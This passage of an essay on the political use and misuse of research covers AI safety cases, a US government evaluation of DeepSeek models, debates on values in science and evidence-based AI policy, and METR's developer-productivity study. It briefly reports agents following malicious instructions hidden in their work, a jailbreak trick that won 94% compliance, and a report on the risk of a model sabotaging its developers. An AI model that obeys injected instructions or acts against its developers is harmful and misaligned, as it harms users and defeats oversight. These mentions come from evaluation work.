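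Anthropic tried out a document of this kind in 2025. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic had started selling the model in May and published the report in October, so the report cannot have been the reason for the release. Anthropic said it was a trial run for later models. METR reviewed the argument at Anthropic's request and agreed with the overall conclusion, but criticised parts of the reasoning. Readers can therefore see where a competent outsider disagreed, which the public could not see for the Nimrod's safety case before the crash.

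Outside review helps only if the reviewers can access the evidence and are willing to object. QinetiQ was an independent adviser on the Nimrod and still failed to catch the fire risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluators, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

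Russell Alexander asked what evidence would change the swine flu vaccine plan, and his question went unanswered. It is a useful question to ask of any AI safety case. If a company cannot name a test result that would make it delay a release, its safety case probably has no influence on whether the release goes ahead. The company may still learn something from writing the safety case, and critics get an argument they can attack, whereas without it the public would have only the company's assurance.

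### The DeepSeek evaluation

Governments can also test AI models themselves. The American body that does this began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its main duties stayed roughly the same, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported at the time.

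The next month, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed the centre to study advanced Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The findings are fairly predictable, because Chinese law requires AI developers to follow the party's line on sensitive topics. The question is still legitimate, since businesses might want to know how far a model follows that line. But "as appropriate" would let officials publish only the unflattering results.

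On 30 September 2025 the centre published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The evaluation covered much more than censorship and used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the results, with a statement from Lutnick near the top. The table also draws on the evaluation's disclaimers, quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

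| Subject | What the centre reported | What Lutnick said |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model did better on almost every benchmark, but the centre did not claim any model was superior "in general" | "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind" |
| Scope | Three models from one Chinese company | The results show the danger of relying on "foreign AI" |
| Risk | Security weaknesses and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security | Relying on foreign AI "is dangerous and shortsighted" |
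| Certainty | Results were preliminary, and the measures had known limitations | "The report is clear" |

Lutnick's first claim describes the test scores fairly, if boastfully. His claim about "foreign AI" goes far beyond the results, because the centre had not tested a French or Canadian model, or even another Chinese company's. He also changed "may pose a risk" to "is dangerous".

The security findings were still serious. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

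The effect of other figures depends more on how they are presented. NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many inaccurate Communist Party narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the underlying rates for one set of questions. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. "Four times as many" sounds alarming, but the difference is easier to weigh when stated as 12 answers in 100 instead of 3.

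The centre also reported that one American model cost 35% less, on average, than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. MeriTalk misreported this as DeepSeek costing 35% more. If the American model costs 65 cents where DeepSeek's costs a dollar, DeepSeek's costs about 54% more, so MeriTalk understated the gap. The error favoured DeepSeek, which suggests carelessness more than bias.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. The centre had not claimed to find any of these, so their absence does not undermine its findings. Hartford's criticism of the evaluation's purpose is stronger, because the administration had ordered the centre to examine Chinese models and then used the results to promote American ones.

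Lutnick already had a position on DeepSeek before the evaluation. Benzinga's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Sounds Alarm On AI Threats* reports that in March 2025 he said he did not want DeepSeek's app or website in America because Chinese apps "all go back home", but he also said he wanted American companies and students to download its open-weight model and build on it. By September he was calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous without making an exception for open-weight models. The evaluation could have changed his mind, since the weaknesses it found are in the model and remain when an American company runs it. He may also have left out the exception only to make the press release more combative.

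### A result that favoured DeepSeek

Seven months later, the centre's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's new open-weight model cost less to use than the most comparable American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This result fits poorly with the idea that the centre's staff wrote the conclusions they were asked for.

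The centre also estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report. The centre had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and had included tests that were not public. A company that doesn't commit in advance can run a model through many benchmarks and publicise the ones it does best on, just as the water ministry could publish the most convenient of five surveys.

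The commitment left some questions open. The centre gave five subjects equal weight, and a different weighting might have made the gap larger or smaller. It also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so the result does not show which model is cheaper on harder tasks. But the centre described these choices, so anyone who disagrees can propose an alternative.

It also put error ranges on its summary scores. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, plus or minus 46, so the two were close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by three, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 multiplies them by about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93%.

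### Why the centre stopped publishing

The centre published that evaluation on 1 May 2026. By the end of June the administration had told it to stop issuing public assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on testing models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, says the instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The centre continued to test models internally.

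Nothing in these accounts suggests that the result on DeepSeek's costs was the reason for the halt. Models that could carry out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had alarmed the administration, and Cairncross wanted security officials to have a larger say. A detailed public account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold some findings, but it would not explain halting reports on how well models do mathematics or what they cost.

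In April of that year the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the president's science and technology office, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

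On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research. Two unnamed former government officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of an altered finding, so for now the concern is about what the arrangement allows.

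The change has real arguments in its favour. Supporters told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

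The centre was never fully independent, since it sat in a department whose secretary put his own statement at the top of its findings. The independence it did have gave it little influence. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre's tests seem to have made little difference, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Christina Boswell would expect an organisation that wants research for show to publicise it and keep the researchers away from decisions. The White House is instead bringing the testers closer and publishing nothing, which looks more like instrumental use. Officials who privately learn that a model can break into power stations may well act on it. Lutnick's treatment of the DeepSeek evaluation, with its triumphant press release, looked much more symbolic.

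Nobody outside can check which it is. While the centre published its reports, readers could compare Lutnick's words with the findings and see where he had exaggerated. If an official now announces that government tests have shown a model to be safe, or a foreign one to be dangerous, there may be no report to check the claim against. This is one reason researchers ask for the right to publish. The administration has also declined to release key internal documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

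Trump has commissioned a separate report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. David Sacks, the council's co-chair, has a low opinion of Anthropic's blackmail study, but he could still oversee a fair report, especially if some of the people writing it disagree with him. The 1972 law covers advisory committees like this one, so the requirements for balanced membership and open meetings that Wright's climate group ignored should apply to the council too.

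## Who is at fault: officials, scientists or the demand that science settle policy?

In most of the cases so far, an official claimed more than the experts had found, so officials are the obvious people to blame. Some scholars blame scientists more, for presenting their politics as research. Others think the problem starts when governments ask science to settle a dispute about values. One influential writer saw nothing wrong with justifying a decision after making it.

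### Officials distort sound research

After seven engineers reviewed the Gulf drilling report, White House staff moved a sentence so that the engineers seemed to endorse a proposed drilling halt they had never seen. More care by the engineers would not have prevented this. If officials are the problem, the remedy is integrity rules that let scientists publish without political approval, bar officials from editing findings, and protect anyone who reports interference from losing their job.

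Rules of this kind can have some effect. The American law on advisory committees helped outsiders get the records of the Energy Department's climate group, and the Environmental Protection Agency stopped relying on the group's report. But the agency went ahead with the repeal that the report was meant to support.

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, doubts in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that such rules address the main problem. In July 2003 two conservative think tanks published a book about the manipulation of science, mostly for liberal causes. A month later the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman released a report accusing the Bush administration of distorting science to benefit its supporters. Both sides assumed that science would guide policy well if people kept politics out of it. Sarewitz suggests that if everyone politicises science, something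 about science may make that easy.

Two sides can accuse each other without being equally guilty, and anyone can check each accusation against the record. Sarewitz doesn't excuse deliberate manipulation, but he thinks ending it would barely affect the disputes he studies. That may be true of long arguments over the environment, but the residents of L'Aquila were not arguing about values. They needed to hear that seismologists could not rule out a strong earthquake, but an official told them there was no danger.

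### Scientists present their preferences as findings

In *Stealth Issue Advocacy*, Roger Pielke (2010) describes scientists who claim to focus on the science while trying to advance a political agenda. He does not object to scientists campaigning openly, but he argues that hidden campaigning weakens the authority of science, because people who notice it start to treat all scientific advice as politics.

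Pielke (2006), in *When Scientists Politicize Science*, gives the example of a 2003 paper arguing that the twentieth century's climate was not unusual compared with the past thousand years. He writes that many scientists' opinions of the paper's quality corresponded to their opinions of the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gases. An editor who published a second version of the paper admitted to following a political agenda, "a bit, anyway".

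Pielke blames what he calls the linear model, the belief that scientists first establish the facts and the facts then determine the policy. Anyone who believes this has a reason to fight political battles by disputing the science. But the model fits badly with the dispute over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners claimed. Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the science of forests but agreed on what to do, while on climate they largely agreed about the science but disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol.

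Pielke wants more scientists to act as "honest brokers of policy options", who set out a range of choices with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Engineers who privately want to drain a reservoir could call the dam "unsafe" and let the minister conclude that the reservoir should be drained. As honest brokers, they would estimate how much draining the reservoir, strengthening the dam wall or installing sirens would each reduce the danger, and what each would cost.

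*Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that Pielke's categories blur when applied to real advisory bodies, and doubts that the honest broker can exist. Somebody has to choose which options to list, for example, and engineers who never think of moving the village narrow the minister's choice. Still, a panel whose members disagree will probably list more options than one enthusiast would, so advisers can get closer to the ideal without reaching it.

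A more serious limitation of Pielke's account is that it doesn't cover scientists who did nothing of the kind and still had their work misused. It fits the flu experts of 1976 who saw a chance to promote preventive medicine, but not the seven drilling engineers.

### Valid facts for every side

Sarewitz thinks the problem would remain even if officials and scientists were all honest. Research on a complicated problem produces a huge number of facts, and people with different values can each build a sound case from them. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". A hydrologist might count the lives that draining a reservoir would protect, an ecologist the birds that nest there, and an economist the farms that use its water. All three could be right, but nobody can weigh their facts against each other without deciding how much a bird or a harvest matters. Sarewitz argues that when causes are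 hard to untangle, every use of facts is selective.

More research can also increase uncertainty. For over a decade, scientists estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Critics then pushed the Energy Department into digging a tunnel. Researchers found traces of atmospheric nuclear tests in the rock 300 metres down, which meant that some water had got there in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the flow between 1 and 30 millimetres a year. This is arguably a success for research, since a wide range is better than a narrow one that is wrong, but it did not bring the two sides closer to agreement.

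Sarewitz proposes arguing about the values first, through politics, and then asking scientists to help with the agreed goal. He points to the 2000 presidential election, in which George W. Bush had a certified lead of 537 votes in Florida and officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted. An unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true count, and most Americans accepted the result.

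When the rules allow only scientific arguments, people have to present their other reasons as scientific ones. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict trade in genetically modified food only on scientific grounds. Yet Sarewitz reports that in many European countries, most people surveyed would refuse such food even if it were safe, good for the environment and cheaper. A government that wants to respect their wishes therefore has to claim a health risk, so the demand that science settle the matter gives that government a motive to overstate a finding.

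The main weakness of Sarewitz's argument is that it can make two bodies of evidence look more evenly matched than they are. In 2004 he cited a discrepancy between surface and satellite temperatures as a credible fact supporting people who doubted global warming. Two years later, the US Climate Change Science Program reported that corrections to the satellite and balloon data had largely removed the discrepancy. But Sarewitz had predicted that resolving it would not settle what to do about the climate, and Americans still disagree about that. Better evidence can end a dispute about facts, as the first cases of variant CJD ended the dispute over whether beef was safe, but still leave people as divided about policy as before.

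### Reasons given after the decision

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone thought policy analysis was more like a lawyer's argument than a scientist's proof. In *Evidence, Argument, and Persuasion in the Policy Process* (1989), he argued that a democratic government has to justify its decisions as well as make them, and that much of the justification properly comes after the decision. A judge, for example, may sense the right verdict early and work out the written opinion later. People don't generally call the opinion dishonest for that reason, and lawyers judge it by whether its reasoning holds up.

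The timing of evidence also supports Majone's view. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy* notes that scientific advisers often have to seek consensus before the knowledge is complete. Some evidence on any decision will therefore arrive after the decision is made, and it would be unreasonable to forbid a minister to cite a study because it came out after she acted.

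But this could excuse almost anything. A water minister who signs a contract in March and quotes the engineers in June to justify it could call that democratic argument, and so could every official who has used research for what Boswell calls its substantiating function. The comparison with a judge is also flawed, because an appeal court that rejects a judge's reasons can overturn the verdict, while a minister whose reason is discredited can often just find another.

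Majone could answer that giving reasons still exposes the minister to criticism she would avoid by keeping silent. That is true only if she describes the research and its role accurately. If she had already made her decision but says the engineers' report led her to it, she misleads people about what would change her mind.

### How sure is sure enough?

A finding may contain a value judgement before any official sees it. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He pointed out that people should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

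Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance of a hidden crack in a dam, and the ministry wants a one-word answer, "cracked" or "sound". If the engineers wrongly answer "sound", the flood will cost £900 million more than repairs would have. If they wrongly answer "cracked", the ministry will waste £100 million on repairs.

Answering "sound" has an expected loss of £180 million (20% of £900 million), and answering "cracked" has an expected loss of £80 million (80% of £100 million). The engineers should therefore answer "cracked", even though the wall is probably sound. At these costs, "cracked" is the better answer whenever the chance of a crack is above 10%. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 50%, and the engineers should answer "sound" on the same evidence.

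In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas takes up this argument from the philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s. One of her main examples elsewhere is dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. If scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, governments may close useful businesses unnecessarily. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, the public stays exposed. Douglas argues that this problem arises well before scientists reach a conclusion, because they have to interpret ambiguous data, choose a level of statistical significance and decide whether to assume that very small doses are harmless. Each choice makes one of the two mistakes more likely.

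### Can hedging keep values out?

Gregor Betz argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) that scientists don't have to answer "cracked" or "sound", though he accepts that anyone forced to do so must weigh the consequences of being wrong. The engineers can report a 20% chance of a crack. If they can't defend that number, they can give a range, show what several models imply or say only that they can't rule a crack out. The minister then decides how much risk to accept, as an elected government should.

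Betz's example is the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge. Authors who can defend a full set of probabilities should state them, and those who know only whether something will rise or fall should say only that.

Douglas had anticipated this reply, arguing that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so engineers who report 20% have judged that figure accurate enough to give to a minister. Betz answers that they can keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns. But someone still has to decide when a claim is secure enough. Criminal courts, for example, demand proof "beyond reasonable doubt" largely because people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

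Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid value judgements in practice, partly because they have to communicate in a set form. For instance, if a ministry's template offers only "low", "medium" and "high", engineers whose estimate is 20% have to choose which label to give it.

When officials remove the hedges, Betz's argument still holds as an account of what the scientists claimed. If the engineers write "a 20% chance" and the minister announces that the wall is sound, the decision to ignore the risk was hers. But the scheme also requires her to receive the hedge and use it, and ministers had stopped repeating Southwood's warning about BSE within months. Engineers who can foresee this have to choose which sentence to put first and which number to make easy to quote. Those choices also make one mistake more likely than the other,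 and the engineers can't avoid them by adding another hedge.

Very weak claims may be the easiest to misuse. Engineers can safely say "We found no crack but cannot rule one out," but a minister can quote the first half to justify leaving the reservoir full or the second half to justify draining it. Betz acknowledges the worry that careful advice could be ignored or lead to worse decisions. He notes that two philosophers who raised it gave no detailed evidence, but thinks it deserves investigation.

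This doesn't mean scientists should quietly adjust their findings to prevent the worse mistake. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, John treats inductive risk as a question about scientists' duties to the people they address, and argues that it doesn't apply to public communication. One reason to agree with him is that members of the public weigh the mistakes differently. If the engineers privately lowered their threshold to protect the valley, farmers who depend on the reservoir could fairly complain that the engineers had made a political decision for them. Lowering the threshold privately would also be stealth advocacy in Pielke's sense.

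### Asking for evidence in order to wait

A government that refuses to act without strong evidence has also chosen a threshold for action, and its choice favours whoever gains from delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can be used to delay action. They consider evidence indispensable, but object to a standard so high that it blocks the rules that would produce more evidence.

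Casper and colleagues compare these calls with older ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both passages beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, who as head of research at British American Tobacco helped the company delay action and later regretted it. He called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

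The oil company Exxon may be a clearer case of publicly contradicting what it knew. Parkhurst cites an investigation of its internal documents, which found that Exxon knew by 1977 that burning fossil fuels could cause harmful climate change. In later decades it called the science "still controversial" and funded groups that disputed it. Exxon responded that it had been committed to climate research throughout.

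Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, because honest people also say evidence is thin, and sometimes they are right. Casper and colleagues caution against lumping together everyone they quote. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That counts against the idea that he called for evidence only as an excuse to do nothing.

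Casper and colleagues have a stronger complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers. The article didn't disclose that five of them had industry ties, including one who was a vice president at Meta. A note was later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the affiliations. The ties don't make the argument wrong, but a reader would want to know about them when judging a call for patience.

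### The case for strong evidence

Acting too early can also kill people. For decades, doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts as a precaution, on the plausible theory that a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Parkhurst describes a 2005 review that found that babies who slept on their fronts were nearly three times as likely to die of sudden infant death syndrome. The reviewers thought that a rigorous review in the 1970s might have prevented over 10,000 deaths in Britain.

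Several of the people Casper and colleagues criticise make a similar argument about AI. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to understand how much danger AI adds to that from existing computer systems, its marginal risk, before they depart from existing rules. The 2023 papers on bioterrorism lacked this comparison. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that nobody has past data to check estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence. The 17 researchers ask for a high standard only when a policy is "highly committal". A mistaken ban can destroy useful work and be hard to repeal.

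No one can meet a high standard of proof for an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this record made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. A strict standard also tempts officials to exaggerate, because a minister who may act only on proof has a reason to present a 3% chance as a certainty.

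The calculation about the cracked dam suggests a compromise: demanding less evidence for cheaper measures. If the needless action cost £1 million instead of £100 million, the threshold would fall from 10% to about 0.1%. Casper and colleagues similarly accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone rules on what developers may do with their systems, but they think it is a reason to adopt rules on how developers work, such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. The 17 researchers are closer to this position than the argument over "evidence-based" policy suggests. They also call for a registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that the proposal gives regulators no particular role.

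The compromise has limits. Casper and colleagues call the cost of a registration rule practically negligible, but many small rules add up, and an imagined catastrophe can be made large enough to justify almost any of them. A useful test is to ask people who want more evidence what result would satisfy them and whether they support the rules needed to gather that evidence. If they can't name such a result, or they oppose every way of looking for it, they are probably not waiting for evidence.

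### What researchers should do on each view

- If officials distort sound work, researchers should secure the right to publish and object publicly when an official overstates their findings.
- If scientists invite misuse by hiding their politics, they should state their preferences openly and set out several policies that fit the finding.
- If every side has valid facts, researchers should identify the disagreement about values and stop promising that the next study will end it.
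- If it is normal to justify decisions afterwards, researchers shouldn't object merely because the decision came first. They should check whether the official describes the finding, and its part in the decision, accurately.
- If calls for evidence can serve delay, researchers should say in advance which results would justify which measures.

A researcher could do all of these. It is harder to decide whether to bring values into the finding itself, but Betz and Douglas disagree about this less than they seem to. Betz points out that Douglas also favours conditional statements that spell out the value assumption. The engineers could write, "There is a 20% chance of a crack, so repairs are worthwhile if missing a crack would be more than four times as bad as repairing a sound wall." They would then have done the arithmetic and left the minister to judge how bad a flood would be.

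## What can researchers write into a study to make it harder to misuse?

Engineers who write that repairs are worthwhile "if missing a crack would be more than four times as bad as repairing a sound wall" make their report harder for a minister to misuse than engineers who write "unsafe". She can still quote half the sentence, but anyone with the report can see what she left out. Researchers can protect other parts of a study in similar ways. Psychologists have tested some of these methods on news readers and press offices, while others are supported only by argument.

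### List the conclusions the study does not support

In July 2025 METR published a finding that was easy to overstate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects. After a programmer had described a task, the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI tools for it.

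The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the researchers allowed AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the tasks with AI happening to be slightly harder.

Becker and colleagues warn readers not to stretch their result or drop its conditions. In the introduction, they write that it does not imply that AI is useless in many realistic settings, or that future models will not speed up the same programmers on the same projects. They add that better ways of using the existing models might also have produced a speed-up. In a later section, they write that AI might help a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

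People dropped the conditions anyway. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blog post, recalls a study showing "that developers who used AI tools were 20% slower than those who didn't". This leaves out how experienced the programmers were, how large their projects were and which AI they used. METR also compared tasks done by the same people, while the quote describes a comparison between two groups. The word "slower" is imprecise too, because someone who takes 19% longer is working about 16% slower (1 divided by 1.19 is 0.84).

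In August 2025, METR began a new experiment to repeat the measurement, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that more programmers were now unwilling to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for this reason, so the experiment was probably missing the tasks on which AI helps most.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
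|---|---|---|
| Original 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thought AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. Readers still misreported the update in opposite directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned of posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original group of programmers as "essentially unchanged", though it had moved from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time.

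The warnings did not prevent all misuse, and nobody can tell whether they prevented some, because METR did not publish a version without them for comparison. They did make it easy for Bowley to correct a mistake by pointing to what METR had written. A list like this takes only a few sentences. Its main drawback is that people can quote it selectively too. A company that sells AI tools could repeat the warning that AI may be useful elsewhere and never mention the slowdown.

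### Put the limit in the headline claim

METR expected many people to see only the trial's main graph, and METR (2025) describes how it chose the graph's title. It considered emphasising that programmers overestimate AI's help. This finding had stronger statistical support than the slowdown, because the interval for the slowdown came close to zero but stayed far from the programmers' forecasts. Emphasising it would also have suited METR's staff, many of whom think AI is advancing quickly. They decided that playing down a measured result would mislead people if their own views were wrong, so they put the slowdown in the title.

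METR then added as much context as it could to the title and subtitle, including the programmers' experience, the size of the projects and the numbers of people and tasks. It had learned to do this from an earlier paper, which measured the length of software tasks AI can complete. Many readers took that paper to cover tasks of every kind. The paper discussed its limits at length, but METR wished it had stated them more clearly in places such as the blog post.

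Health news provides better evidence on where to put a limit. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested two changes to press releases, using 312 releases from nine British press offices. The first change matched the headline and main claims to the evidence. If a study had found only a correlation, for example, the release would say that wine "may increase" cancer risk, not that it "increases" it. The second added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The researchers suggested changes to releases chosen at random, and press officers were free to refuse. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

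| What appeared in the news | When the press release had it | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched to the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched to the evidence | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 20% | Under 1% |

Four out of five stories dropped the separate statement, even when the press release included it. A hedge in the headline was kept more often, because a journalist who copies the headline also copies the hedge.

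The table compares press releases as the press offices issued them, so it shows a correlation. The randomized comparison found smaller effects. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had set out to change the headline and in 52% when they had not. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% and 10% of stories, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

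The groups of press releases were too similar for a sensitive test. About 40% of those chosen to include a statement contained one when issued, but so did about 17% of the others, because some press officers had included one unprompted. If one news story in five repeats such a statement from its press release, that 23-point gap should produce a gap of only about 5 points in the news, which is what Adams and colleagues found.

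Many researchers fear that cautious claims will get less coverage. In the randomized comparison, 55% of press releases made the news whether or not the researchers had set out to match the releases' claims to the evidence. With the added statement, 53% made the news, compared with 56% without it. The interval around that difference rules out a collapse in coverage, but not a fall from 56% to about 50%.

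In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) found that people who read a story with a caveat thought the scientists were less confident but found the story just as interesting. A caveat that gave a reason for caution worked better than one that only asked for more research. In one experiment, putting "one caveat to the findings" before an irrelevant fact about the brain also made the scientists seem less confident. Readers can evidently react to the word "caveat" without learning what the limit is, so researchers should name the misreading they want to prevent.

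The same researchers asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom which of 16 press releases deserved a story. A strong caveat made no measurable difference to their choices. Only 17 of the 323 reasons they gave for accepting or rejecting press releases with caveats concerned caution or the need for more research. Bott and colleagues acknowledge that experienced journalists might be less forgiving of caveats.

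It may also matter who states the limit. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, summarises a study by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke in which the public saw researchers as more objective when the researchers disclosed the uncertainty themselves. This is a reason for researchers to write the caveat into the study rather than leave it to a critic.

### Put numbers beside words

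If Southwood's working party had called the human risk from BSE "remote (less than 1%)", people could more easily have noticed when ministers changed it to "very remote". A range given in numbers is also harder to present as a certainty, as long as the speaker quotes the whole range.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives fixed meanings to its probability terms. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at an American university to read 13 sentences in the report's style. For each sentence, they estimated the intended probability and gave the lowest and highest values it could have.

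Some volunteers saw only the words, while others could also open the panel's table of meanings at any time. Only 3% of the first group and 6% of the second gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%. More than a quarter of those with the table gave a range entirely below 90%. People tended to read extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale, so near-certainties sounded less certain, and remote risks more probable, than intended.

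The test was harder than it needed to be because the researchers had reversed some sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely". This produced double negatives such as "it is unlikely that future tropical cyclones will not become more intense", which may have confused people. But the volunteers also misread "very likely" in sentences without double negatives.

Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the term every time it appeared. Budescu and colleagues report that this format was effective and recommend it. The panel amended its guidelines partly in response to their paper, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, whose author has worked with them. Budescu (2016) later proposed that the panel let authors narrow the range where the data allow, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)".

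Researchers may worry that giving a range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this concern in four online experiments and on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some also saw a numerical range, and others saw a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

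Average trust in the figure was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop with the range could have been due to chance, but the four experiments together suggest it was real. Trust in the people who produced the figure barely changed when they gave a range. In an experiment on immigration, people who welcomed immigrants and people who opposed them reacted similarly to the uncertainty.

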